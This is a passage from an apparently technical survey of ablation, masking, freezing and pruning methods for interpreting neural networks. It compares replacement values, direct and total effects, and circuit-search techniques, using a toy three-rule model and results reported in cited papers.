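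The components with large gaps shrink the most. Averaged over all 156, the gap falls from 0.0405 under mean ablation to 0.0035 under optimal ablation, which leaves only about 9 per cent of it, compared with 33 per cent for the median component. Those are the components that an experimenter would pick out as important, so their reported effects may be the most inflated. (This is one small model on one task, and optimal ablation has the additional cost of fitting a constant for every component.)

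### Whether conclusions survive a change of replacement

Several papers from 2026 repeat their experiments with a second replacement value, and large effects usually appear with both values. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that dropping the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B most important for grade-school maths problems lowered the score by 40.6 per cent with zeros and 36.3 per cent with means. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks groups of components in GPT-2 small by their role in recalling facts, and the first layer's MLP ranks first under both zero and mean ablation, although the size of the effect differs.

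In the broadest check, Li and Subramani dropped sets of components that appeared important for one of six tasks, in five models, and measured the loss of accuracy on that task and on the others. For sets of heads and MLPs, the losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. Both methods supported their main conclusion that dropping the heads and MLPs found for one task damages the other tasks about as much as that one. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was lower, at 0.86 or 0.80 depending on how the researchers had selected the neurons.

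Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a search may also find different components for the same model and task depending on whether the replacement value comes from zero, mean or resample ablation. But different sets of components don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. When the researchers searched for the connections that models use to copy tokens, they found different sets for common and rare tokens, yet the connections specific to one set also helped with tokens of other frequencies.

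The choice of replacement can also change how components rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tries to find the heads in GPT-2 small that compensate when others are dropped on the indirect-object task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by dropping them one at a time scored 0.603 when they were replaced with zeros and 0.753 with means. A ranking that accounts for other dropped heads scored 0.941 to 0.974 across the four replacements tested. Part of the apparent sensitivity to the replacement value may therefore come from a weak experimental design.

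The choice of replacement matters most when an experimenter keeps a few components and replaces everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identifies the parts of a transformer behind a given prediction. Replacing those parts gave results within seven percentage points of each other under zero, mean and resample ablation. Keeping them and replacing the rest preserved the prediction in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, but in only 3 per cent with resampled values. Zeros do better for a reason unrelated to the parts being kept. Most of what the model writes at a position pushes away from the predicted token, and zeroing the rest removes that opposition. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where one selection of heads retained 69.9 per cent of the accuracy on its own, although dropping the same heads lowered accuracy by only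 5.6 per cent.

Most of these checks compare zero with the mean. If the two agree, that is good evidence that the result isn't specific to using zero, but both can overstate a component's importance in the same way. On the indirect-object task, mean and resample ablation had almost identical rank correlations with counterfactual ablation, but both gave gaps several times larger than necessary.

### Masked images and missing words

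The same problem is easier to see when part of an input is removed. Explanation methods for images usually cover the removed region with black, grey or an average colour. Ordinary photographs rarely contain large black squares, so the altered image is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the images the model was trained on.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly labels a brain scan "tumour". Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumour changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. An explanation based on that run would attribute the diagnosis to the blacked-out patches.

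They call the general tendency *missingness bias* and measure it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between distributions, of the class frequencies on masked images from those on clean images:

bias = Σ q ln(q / p)

Here p is the share of clean images that the model assigns to a class, q is the corresponding share of masked images, and the sum runs over the classes. If a model labels half the clean scans "tumour" but only a fifth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.19. The measure is imperfect because random masks sometimes cover the tumour, which makes "healthy" a reasonable answer. The researchers report that the skew persists when they avoid masking the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

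MCal corrects the model's scores without changing the model. It multiplies the vector of scores by a matrix and adds a constant vector, both fitted so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the clean one. With two classes, this takes only six fitted numbers. On the brain scans, the correction improved the explanations from LIME and SHAP. But the fitting also favors restoring the original label when the mask has hidden the evidence for it. The resulting explanation also describes the model plus its correction, rather than the model alone.

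Another remedy is to fill the gap with realistic content, for instance from an image-generating model. The explanation then depends partly on the second model's output, and realistic content can also mislead. Replacing a tumour with healthy tissue makes a scan look normal, which adds evidence of health instead of only removing evidence of the tumour.

Inside a network, whether a value is out of distribution is also a poor guide to choosing a replacement. As Li and Janson note, a neuron's value is almost fully determined by the values of its neighbours, so changing one neuron alone nearly always creates a combination that never occurred in training. Some of those combinations are harmless, because the later layers respond as they would have without the change.

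### Switching off activations instead of covering pixels

*Activation-Deactivation* does away with the fill colour. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), who introduce it in *Activation-Deactivation*, leave the masked pixels as they are and switch off the internal values, or *activations*, that depend on them. Their implementation, ConvAD, works on convolutional networks, which compute each activation from a small window of the layer before. A mask travels through the network alongside the image, with 1 for a visible position and 0 for a masked one:

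1. At each convolution, ConvAD computes the fraction of each window that is visible.
2. If the fraction is above a threshold τ, the corresponding position in the new mask is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
3. At set checkpoints, such as just before the next convolution, ConvAD multiplies the activations by the mask, which sets the masked ones to zero.

A row of six pixels fits four windows that are three pixels wide. If the row's mask is 1 1 1 0 0 0, the windows have visible fractions of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With τ = 0, the new mask is 1 1 1 0, so only the window with no visible pixels is switched off. With τ = 0.5, the new mask is 1 1 0 0.

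Chanchal and colleagues prove that when nothing is masked, the network with checkpoints gives exactly the same output as the original. Every visible fraction is then 1, so the mask stays at 1 throughout and multiplying by it changes nothing. The proof doesn't cover images with masked regions. LayerMask, an earlier method with a similar aim, can give a different output from the original model even on a complete image.

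Masking still leaks some information from the masked pixels. The windows with fractions of 2/3 and 1/3 combine visible and masked pixels into one number, and no later step can separate them. A higher τ reduces the leakage but also discards visible pixels near the border. Scattered masks are the worst case because almost every window straddles a border.

ConvAD needs no masking values for the pixels, but it still writes zeros deeper in the network. It therefore doesn't remove the need for masking values completely, although Chanchal and colleagues, who developed it, say it does. A black square at the input produces activations that spread from layer to layer, whereas ConvAD clears the masked region again at each checkpoint.

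ConvAD was tested on ResNet-50, RegNetY-12GF and EfficientNet-V2, with 150 images from each of three datasets. The test for each image was to find a minimal sufficient pixel set (a small group of pixels that is enough for the network to give the same label), paste it onto 100 other backgrounds, and count how often the label stayed the same. On plain coloured backgrounds, the sets found with ConvAD usually kept the label more often than those found with fixed fill colours, and no single colour was consistently the best alternative. On photographs of other things, ConvAD's sets kept the label only about 20 per cent of the time at the strictest confidence setting.

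ConvAD's sets were also larger, which makes this comparison less impressive. At the same confidence setting, these were the average sizes on ImageNet photographs, as a share of the image:

| Network | ConvAD | Zero fill | Average fill | Largest set from any fixed fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 11.0% | 13.0% | 21.8% |
| RegNetY-12GF | 15.9% | 6.3% | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 26.7% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 18.5% |

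Pasting a quarter of an ibex onto a blue background should preserve the label more often than pasting a tenth. Chanchal and colleagues make this point about a version of LayerMask that finds enormous sets, and it also applies to ConvAD. ConvAD's advantage was most prominent on RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2, the two networks where its sets were much larger than those from every fixed fill. But its sets contained about as few redundant pixels as those of the best alternatives, so the additional pixels probably aren't just filler.

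The test does clearly show that the removal method affects which pixels end up in the explanation. Pixel sets from different fill colours overlapped by 0.56 to 0.78, where 1 means identical sets, while ConvAD's overlapped with them by at most 0.47. For one photograph of an ibex, every fixed fill produced a pixel set that EfficientNet-V2 labelled "ibex" even though the set contained no part of the animal.

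### Training a model to expect masking

One fix for a model that has never seen masked inputs is to include them in its training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) do this for text in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They start with RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained to fill in masked words. Such pre-training usually masks only 12 to 15 per cent of the words, whereas a removal experiment may mask any share of them, up to the whole text. The model may also lose its ability to handle masked words during fine-tuning for a specific task.

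Madsen and colleagues' *masked fine-tuning* leaves half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, it picks a random masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and masks that share of the words. On average across 16 classification datasets, this did not reduce performance on complete texts. To check whether masked texts had become familiar to the model, they used a statistical test to compare its internal values on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar.

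Explanation methods that work by masking words became consistently more faithful in these models, meaning that masking the words they ranked highest damaged performance more, relative to masking random words. The experimenter also tests the same model that people would use, whereas retraining after each removal produces a different model.

However, masked fine-tuning can't explain an existing model that was trained without it, and it changes what the model learns. Li and Janson make this second objection to *dropout*, a training method that randomly zeroes internal components. After dropout, zero is a neutral value and zero ablation measures deletion accurately. But dropout also trains the model to spread its computation over many redundant components, so each one matters less. Masked fine-tuning probably has a similar effect on words, since it trains the model to predict from whichever ones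 remain.

ConvAD has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It needs no training and preserves the original model's output on complete images, so it can explain a network already in use. But the network was not trained to treat large blocks of zeros in its middle layers as missing information, so it may treat them as evidence. ConvAD also needs access to the network's internals and so far works only on convolutional networks, although Chanchal and colleagues plan to extend it to transformers.

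## Freezing the rest of the computation to isolate a component's own effect

In the three-rule model, the prediction change of 0.9 from dropping rule A mixes two effects, the loss of A's vote and the smaller divisor. To separate them, an experimenter can remove A's vote and freeze the divisor at its value from the intact run:

(0.6 − 0.4) / 1.0 = **0.2**

The prediction change is now 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, which is A's strength times its vote. The same calculation for the other rules gives:

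| Dropped rule | Change, divisor recomputed | Change, divisor frozen at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.56 | 1.4 |

With the divisor frozen, the output is a sum of three terms and dropping a rule removes its term, so the changes from dropping each rule add up to the output of 1.4. C has a larger effect than B when the divisor is allowed to change, but a smaller effect when it is frozen.

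Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. Without A, this model would output 0.5, a change of 0.9, whereas A's vote contributed 1.2 to the original output of 1.4.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take the standard terms for this distinction from causal inference and apply them to language models. Let y(c, m) be the output when a component has the value c and everything between it and the output has the values m. Replacing c with c′ turns m into m′ if the later parts are free to react. With signs that match the prediction change (McGrath and colleagues subtract the other way round), the definitions are:

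- total effect = y(c, m) − y(c′, m′)
- direct effect = y(c, m) − y(c′, m)
- indirect effect = y(c, m) − y(c, m′)

For the indirect effect, the later parts react as if the component were gone, but the output still receives the component's original value.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total if the two routes add at the output, but not in the three-rule model, where one route divides the other. Rule A has a total effect of 0.9 and a direct effect of 1.2. For the indirect effect, we keep the votes at 1.4 and let the divisor fall to 0.4, so the output is 3.5 and the effect is 1.4 − 3.5 = −2.1. The direct and indirect effects therefore sum to −0.9, not 0.9. Subtracting the direct effect from the total instead gives −0.3, the effect of the smaller divisor once A's vote has gone. Both −2.1 and −0.3 are reasonable measures of what happens through the divisor, so a paper that reports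 an "indirect effect" has to give its formula.

In a transformer, the residual stream makes all three effects easy to compute. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, use this recipe for an attention head:

- **Total:** replace the head's output and let everything downstream react.
- **Direct:** leave the forward pass alone until the very end, then subtract the head's output from the stream and add the replacement.
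- **Indirect:** replace the head's output, let the later layers react, then swap the original output back in at the very end.

An experimenter can also freeze only some of what comes after the component. Each choice leaves out a different part of the component's influence.

### Attention patterns

An attention head first computes an *attention pattern*, the weights each position gives to earlier positions, and then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Dropping an early head can therefore affect a later head in two ways, by changing its attention pattern or by changing the information it copies.

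Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two ablations on this basis. A *full ablation* is the ordinary kind, with zeros as the replacement value. A *pattern-preserving ablation* takes two runs:

1. Run the model normally, save every attention pattern and discard the output.
2. Run it again with the head's output set to zero, and force every head to use its saved pattern.

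With the attention patterns frozen, later heads attend to the same positions as before, and only the information they copy can change. Each head is then a linear function of its input. In a transformer without MLPs, dropping a head is therefore equivalent to subtracting every term that involves it from the logits, apart from the rescaling by normalisation. MLPs break this equivalence because their response to two heads together is not the sum of their responses to each. For example, if an MLP can use the output of either of two heads, dropping one may barely change the MLP's output.

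Freezing the attention patterns hides the effect of any head that works by directing another head's attention. *Induction heads*, which continue repeated text, depend on such a head. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". To find the position after the first "Mrs", it relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it. If an experimenter drops the earlier head but freezes the patterns, the induction head still attends to "Dursley" and copies it.

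Olsson and colleagues report that in small models without MLPs, almost all *in-context learning* comes from induction heads. They measure in-context learning by how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Their main results use pattern-preserving ablation, which doesn't count the earlier heads' role in directing the induction heads. The finding is strong evidence that induction heads deliver the information, but this method can't measure how much they depend on other heads to find it.

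In some cases, nearly all of a head's effect comes from its attention pattern. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. In Llama-3, a single head in layer 17 had the strongest influence on whether the model chose that answer. Replacing that head's output with its output from a run without the passage raised the probability of the right answer by 47.28 percentage points on average. Replacing only its attention pattern raised it by 42.10 points, 89 per cent as much.

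Sun and colleagues then altered attention layers further upstream. Freezing the attention patterns of the deciding heads suppressed the resulting changes of answer. An experimenter who ran only pattern-preserving ablations would therefore badly underestimate the effect of those upstream layers. Running the ablations both with and without freezing is more informative, because the difference shows how much of the effect depends on where later heads attend. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recommends freezing attention weights for a similar reason. Some interventions that overwrite one direction of a vector can draw extra attention to a position, even where replacing the whole vector would not. Freezing separates this from the effect of the information the position passes on.

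### Normalisation scales

Normalisation acts like the divisor in the three-rule model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that dropping a component usually shrinks the residual stream's vector, so normalisation amplifies everything else and partly makes up for the loss. Freezing the normalisation scale removes this compensation.

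Some neurons, however, act mainly by changing the scale. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), normalisation divides it by its length, 5, and the final score is the first number of the result, 3/5 = 0.6. Dropping the neuron that wrote the 4 changes the stream to (3, 0), so its length falls to 3 and the score rises to 1. The neuron's total effect is therefore 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. With the length frozen at 5, dropping the neuron leaves the score at 0.6, so its direct effect is zero even though it was lowering the score.

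In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found *entropy neurons* in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons write large values in directions that the final matrix maps to almost zero. This makes the vector larger, so normalisation shrinks all the logits together. The model becomes less confident but usually predicts the same token.

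To show this in GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's value with its mean and measured the absolute change in loss twice, once with the final scale recomputed (the total effect, TE) and once with it frozen (the direct effect, DE). The share of the effect that runs through the scale is 1 − DE/TE. If the loss changed by 0.010 with the scale recomputed and by 0.002 with it frozen, the share would be 80 per cent. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

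Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the same mechanism by replacing each normalisation scale in GPT-2 models with a constant during fine-tuning. Replacing any of three such neurons with its mean raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. The effect also shrank in a control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalisation, so fine-tuning explains part of the reduction but not the effect's complete disappearance.

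Freezing the scale matters for ordinary attention heads too. Baroni and colleagues scored every head in GPT-2 small by subtracting its output from the final residual stream, first with the scale frozen and then with it recomputed. The two scores differed by 49 per cent of the average effect. (They call the recomputed version the "direct effect", whereas McGrath and colleagues and Stolfo and colleagues use that name for the frozen one.)

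*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that patching one component of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla barely changes the final scale. But a small change in scale can still be large next to the contribution of one head, because the scale multiplies the whole logit. A 1 per cent change moves a logit of 20 by 0.2, which is half the size of a contribution of 0.4.

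Freezing the scale can make the measured damage smaller or larger, and it is hard to predict which. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that deleted four coordinates with unusually large values wherever they entered certain attention layers. In a model with 340 million parameters, the average score on four benchmarks fell from 28.91 to 4.49 per cent with the scale recomputed, but only to 15.23 per cent with it frozen. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, freezing made the damage worse, with a score of 22.27 per cent instead of 28.91. Recomputing the scale amplifies the remaining coordinates, which apparently hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one. Only the scale at the point of deletion was frozen, so these figures still include how later parts of the model responded to the deletion.

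### On/off gates

Many networks use *ReLU* neurons, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Each neuron behaves like a gate that is either open or closed. For a network with one hidden layer, let G be a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for every open gate and zeros everywhere else:

h = G(W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂h + b₂

G normally depends on the input x, which is what makes the network nonlinear. If an experimenter freezes G, substituting the first line into the second gives:

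y = (W₂GW₁)x + (W₂Gb₁ + b₂)

The frozen network computes a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector, so it is *affine* in its input. Deeper frozen networks are also affine, because an affine function of an affine function is affine. The output therefore splits exactly into one term for each input feature plus a constant.

The frozen formula matches the real network on every input that leaves all the gates unchanged. For example, in the network y = ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 2), the first gate is open and the second is closed at x = 1. Freezing the gates there gives y = x, which is correct for any x from 0 to 2. At x = 3 the second gate is also open, so the real output is 3 − 3 = 0, but the frozen formula still gives 3.

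Dropping a component can also flip gates. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2 from component P and −0.5 from component Q, and outputs 1.5. Without P, its input is −0.5, so the gate closes and the output is 0, a change of 1.5. With the gate frozen open, the output is −0.5, a change of 2. The frozen changes for P and Q (2 and −0.5) add up to the neuron's output, but only because the frozen run allows a negative value that no ReLU neuron can produce. In a large network, removing an important component will almost certainly flip some gates, so the frozen description is more reliable for small changes than for complete removal.

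Many language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. These have no on/off states to freeze, but experimenters can still hold the nonlinear part constant. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this for normalisation, attention and MLP nonlinearities together, so a change in one MLP's output spreads linearly through the rest of the model.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar method to an image-generating model, freezing the normalisation scales and attention weights in 16 blocks. On the original input, the frozen attention matches the real attention to within rounding error. The method guarantees this match by adding a correction term equal to any remaining difference, so the match does not show that the frozen model predicts what the real model does after a change.

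### Freezing everything after the component

The strictest option is to freeze every later component, so that the dropped one can reach the output only through the residual stream. The final stream is a sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every component. If σ is the frozen scale and W the final matrix, then:

logits = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)W / σ

The direct effect of setting component cᵢ to zero is its own term, cᵢW/σ. One forward pass therefore gives the direct effects of all the components, whereas measuring their total effects takes a separate run for each. For the 5,120 attention heads in Chinchilla 70B, that means 5,120 runs.

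Freezing the rest of the computation discards any effect the component has through other components. Only attention can move information between positions, so a component has no direct effect on the next token unless it writes at the last position in the text. An attention head that gathers essential facts at an earlier word therefore scores zero.

Experimenters can also freeze everything except one route, a technique called *path patching*. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how one head affects the output through another without freezing the components between them. The paper acknowledges that its scores therefore include paths through those components and don't establish that the first head affects the second directly.

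The reverse test freezes only the suspected route and checks whether the effect disappears. *The Key Handoff* (2026), a study of how language models look up information, does this with eight attention heads in one layer of Nemotron-H. Holding those heads' outputs fixed sharply reduced the effect under study, so little of it gets through without them. Injecting only the changes in their outputs nearly reproduced the effect, which shows that this route can carry it. In a related model, Nemotron-3 Nano, part of the effect survived the freezing because that model has another attention layer later.

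### Direct and total effects of the same components

McGrath and colleagues compared the total and direct effects of every layer in the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport a person plays. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The two effects were poorly correlated except in the last layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. When a later layer was removed, the rest of the network often made up for part of the loss.

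Lieberum and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of individual heads and MLPs in Chinchilla 70B on the task of choosing the right letter in multiple-choice questions. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80 per cent of all positive direct effects, then measured the total effect of each by copying in its value from a prompt with a different correct answer. The total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat".

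The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. Head 18 in layer 24 had a larger total effect than direct effect, because it acted mostly through other heads. It moves information about the correct answer to the last position, where later heads use it to find the right letter. Because the 45 components were chosen for their large direct effects, the comparison probably misses many others like this head.

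Gould and colleagues measured all three effects for one head in Pythia-1.4B that helps the model continue sequences, such as "Monday, Tuesday". For each effect, they took the cases in which the head lowered the loss and calculated what share of the improvement came from each kind of text. These are the results with resample ablation:

| Kind of text | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
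| Next item in a sequence | 33% | 5.8% | 30% |
| Acronym | 11% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Later item in a sequence | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Repeated token | 11% | 8% | 6.2% |

The head's direct contribution mainly helps continue sequences, while its influence through later components mostly helps with other things. Gould and colleagues also argue that the direct effect is the largest of the three. These percentages can't establish that, because each column shows how one effect is divided, not how large it is.

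### A state the model never enters

The usual objection to freezing is that it puts the model in a state it would never enter by itself. In the toy model, removing rule C leaves only two votes, both +2, so any weighted average of them is 2, but the frozen run gives 1.8.

Inconsistent states may also distort measurements in real models. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. Four of the six heads it considers important had negative direct effects, between −1.13 and −2.95. The paper attributes this to copying one head's output into a run without the upstream signal that normally accompanies it. That is possible, but the negative effects could also come from heads that push toward the wrong class, as rule C would if the right answer were "yes".

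Defenders of freezing can reply that it answers a narrower but well-defined question. When an experimenter freezes everything after a component and sets the component to zero, the change in the output reveals one term of a sum that the intact model computed. It doesn't matter whether the model could output 1.8, because the calculation only shows that C contributed −0.4 to the 1.4. Ablations without freezing often create unnatural states too.

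I think this reply succeeds for complete freezing, but it is weaker for partial freezing.

If the attention patterns are frozen but the MLPs are not, the MLPs respond nonlinearly to a mixture of old and new values. The result is no longer a term in the original sum, so it is open to the same doubts as any other artificial run.

### Which effect to report

Whether to freeze the rest of the computation depends on the claim. Experimenters should report the unfrozen change if they are describing what the model would do without a component, for example before deleting it, because the other parts will be free to change once it is gone. If they are dividing the intact model's output among its components, they should report the frozen changes and list exactly what they froze.

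A claim about how a component works, or a claim that it doesn't matter, needs both the total and the direct effect as evidence. A large total effect with a small direct effect means the component acts through whatever was frozen, as the entropy neurons do. A large direct effect with a small total effect means later parts cancel or replace the component's contribution. In both cases, reporting only the smaller effect would make the component look unimportant.

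## Pruning down to a set that suffices

Pruning reverses the single-component test by keeping a chosen set and dropping everything else. If the model still makes the same prediction, the set is *sufficient* for that prediction. A sufficient set is *minimal* if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. Researchers call a set of components and connections a *circuit* when they claim it produces a given behaviour, and they usually test that claim by checking whether the set is sufficient.

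The three-rule model is small enough to test every set:

| Rules kept | Calculation | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.4 / 1.0 | 1.4 | yes |
| A and B | 1.8 / 0.9 | 2.0 | yes |
| A and C | 0.8 / 0.7 | 1.14 | yes |
| B and C | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.5 | yes |
| A | 1.2 / 0.6 | 2.0 | yes |
| B | 0.6 / 0.3 | 2.0 | yes |
| C | −0.4 / 0.1 | −4.0 | no |

Rules A and B each suffice alone for "yes", so this prediction has two minimal sufficient sets. Neither set reproduces the original score of 1.4, because pruning also removes C's opposing vote. If the test required a score within 0.3 of the original, A and C together would be the only sufficient set short of the whole model. A claim of sufficiency therefore has to state whether the set preserves the prediction or the score, and how closely the score must match.

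Real networks also have several sufficient sets for one prediction. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) divides photographs into regions and looks for separate groups of regions that each preserve a classifier's prediction. In its examples, each image has three to six such groups. For photographs that the network labels "Egyptian cat", the groups include the left and right eyes and the left and right ears.

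### Searching for a set

A large network has too many sets of components to test them all. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, or *edges*, when its attention heads and MLPs are treated as nodes. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of input features for a ReLU network is NP-complete, even when each dropped feature has one fixed replacement value. For n features, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a set no more than n^(1−ε) times the smallest size, for any ε above zero. Keeping all n features already guarantees a set at most n times the smallest size, so no efficient method can guarantee much better unless P = NP. These results concern the worst case, and heuristics may still do well on ordinary networks.

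*Greedy removal* drops components one at a time and restores any whose loss breaks the prediction. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes ACDC, a program that searches the edges of a transformer this way. The result depends on the order in which removals are tried. In the three-rule model, trying to remove A first leaves {B} as the sufficient set, while trying to remove B first leaves {A}.

A single greedy pass can also stop too early. Suppose the output has to stay above 1.2. Dropping A gives 0.5 and dropping B gives 1.14, so the search restores both. It then drops C, which gives 2.0, and ends with A and B. But A alone also gives 2.0. B became removable only after C was dropped, and a single pass doesn't test B again.

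*Ranking then cutting* means scoring every component separately and keeping those above a threshold. A component's score can be the change in the prediction when it alone is dropped, or a gradient-based estimate of that change, which takes less compute. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) converts the pixel scores from several popular explanation methods into sets this way, then measures how sufficient each set is as the threshold varies. The method is fast, but it doesn't account for how a component's importance changes once others are removed.

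*Learned masks* search over all components together. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give every node an adjustable number and keep the node if that number is positive. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss on a task plus a penalty for each node kept. An on/off switch has no useful slope, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. At every target loss, the learned masks found much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient-based scores. But they take a lot of compute, and Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task to tune the settings.

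Khadka instead trains one program by reinforcement learning to cut edges for many behaviours, starting from 3,000 preselected edges of GPT-2 small. On seven behaviours not used in training, the program returned circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges, and brief further training reduced them to between 290 and 700. For one logic task, the circuit shrank from 1,175 edges to 290 and matched the full model's predictions better than before. The size of a reported circuit therefore depends heavily on the search. Khadka also checked that random sets of the same size fail, but this is an easy test to pass, since a few hundred random edges are unlikely to form many unbroken routes from input to output.

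### Pruning by activity or by effect

An approach that needs less computation is to remove parts that are seldom or only weakly active, without measuring how the predictions change. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination*, do this in a model that predicts how much water passes through a membrane. The model averages its rules' outputs, weighted by firing strength, as in the three-rule example, except that each rule's output is given by a formula. Three input features, each of which can be low, medium or high, give 27 rules. Khaled and colleagues add up each rule's firing strength over the training data and remove any rule with less than 1 per cent of the total, which leaves 15.

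The votes were fitted only after pruning, so there were no earlier predictions to preserve. The same threshold would be riskier in a model whose votes are already fitted. Dropping a rule lowers the output by s(v − y)/(1 − s), where s is the rule's share of the total weight, v its vote and y the intact output. At s = 0.01, dropping a rule whose vote is 3 units from the output moves the output by about 0.03, but dropping one whose vote is 300 units away moves it by about 3. A rule can also have a low average share but be decisive on a few inputs. If it carries all the weight on one input in 200 and none elsewhere, its average share is about 0.5 per cent. The threshold would remove it, leaving that input to rules that barely apply to it.

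In some models, removing a component that is never active on a dataset can't change any prediction on that dataset. In *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) prune lists of rules that imitate a neural network. When several rules apply to an input, only the one with the highest accuracy on a reference dataset determines the prediction. Müller and colleagues count how often each rule determines a prediction on this dataset and remove those that never do. Every prediction on the reference data stays the same, because the rule that determined it is still there. Predictions on new inputs may change, because a deleted rule might have determined them.

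Across 2,100 rule lists, this "safe pruning" removed an average of 5 to 16 per cent of the rules, depending on the explanation method that produced them. A looser version, which lets accuracy on the reference data fall by up to 5 per cent, removed 31 to 45 per cent. Average performance on held-out data hardly changed in either case.

A neuron's activity is a poor guide to which neurons to keep because it has no fixed scale. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes the neuron's activity 10 times as large and its variance 100 times as large. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) rescaled neurons this way and kept those with the highest variance. The sets kept in functionally identical networks had an overlap of 0.35, where 1 means identical sets and about a third is expected by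 chance. Selecting neurons by their variance times the squared size of their outgoing weights gave an overlap of 1.0. That product estimates a neuron's effect on the logits, measured by how far they move when the neuron's mean replaces its value.

Pruning by activity is therefore safe when an inactive component can't have any effect, or when someone will refit the model and only the final accuracy matters. Pruning by prediction change is safe for the inputs tested, provided the experimenter removes the whole set at once and measures the effect. In the three-rule model, removing A or B alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both does.

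Refitting is normal when the purpose of pruning is to save computation. In one of Asiaee's experiments, fine-tuning after pruning brought every method to within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62 per cent accuracy, even when the neurons were chosen at random. Accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore almost no evidence of which neurons the original model used. Pruning to explain a model has to keep the original weights. It also has to treat an improvement as a discrepancy, because a circuit that performs better than the full model is missing something that lowered the full model's performance, just as A alone gives 2.0 because C is missing.

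### Three strengths of sufficiency

Whether a set suffices also depends on what replaces everything else. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three definitions for input features, which also work for components:

- **Baseline:** the prediction stays the same with one fixed replacement.
- **Probabilistic:** it stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when the replacement is random.
- **Robust:** it stays the same for every replacement in a specified range.

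For the three-rule model, suppose a dropped rule's strength can take any value from 0 to 1. The table shows the result of fixing the dropped strengths at zero, drawing them uniformly at random, and choosing the values that push the output down furthest:

| Rules kept | Output with zeros | Chance of "yes" with random strengths | Worst output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 55% | −1.75 |
| B | 2.0 | 40% | −2.6 |
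| A and B | 2.0 | 45% | −1.2 |
| A and C | 1.14 | 100% | 1.14 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

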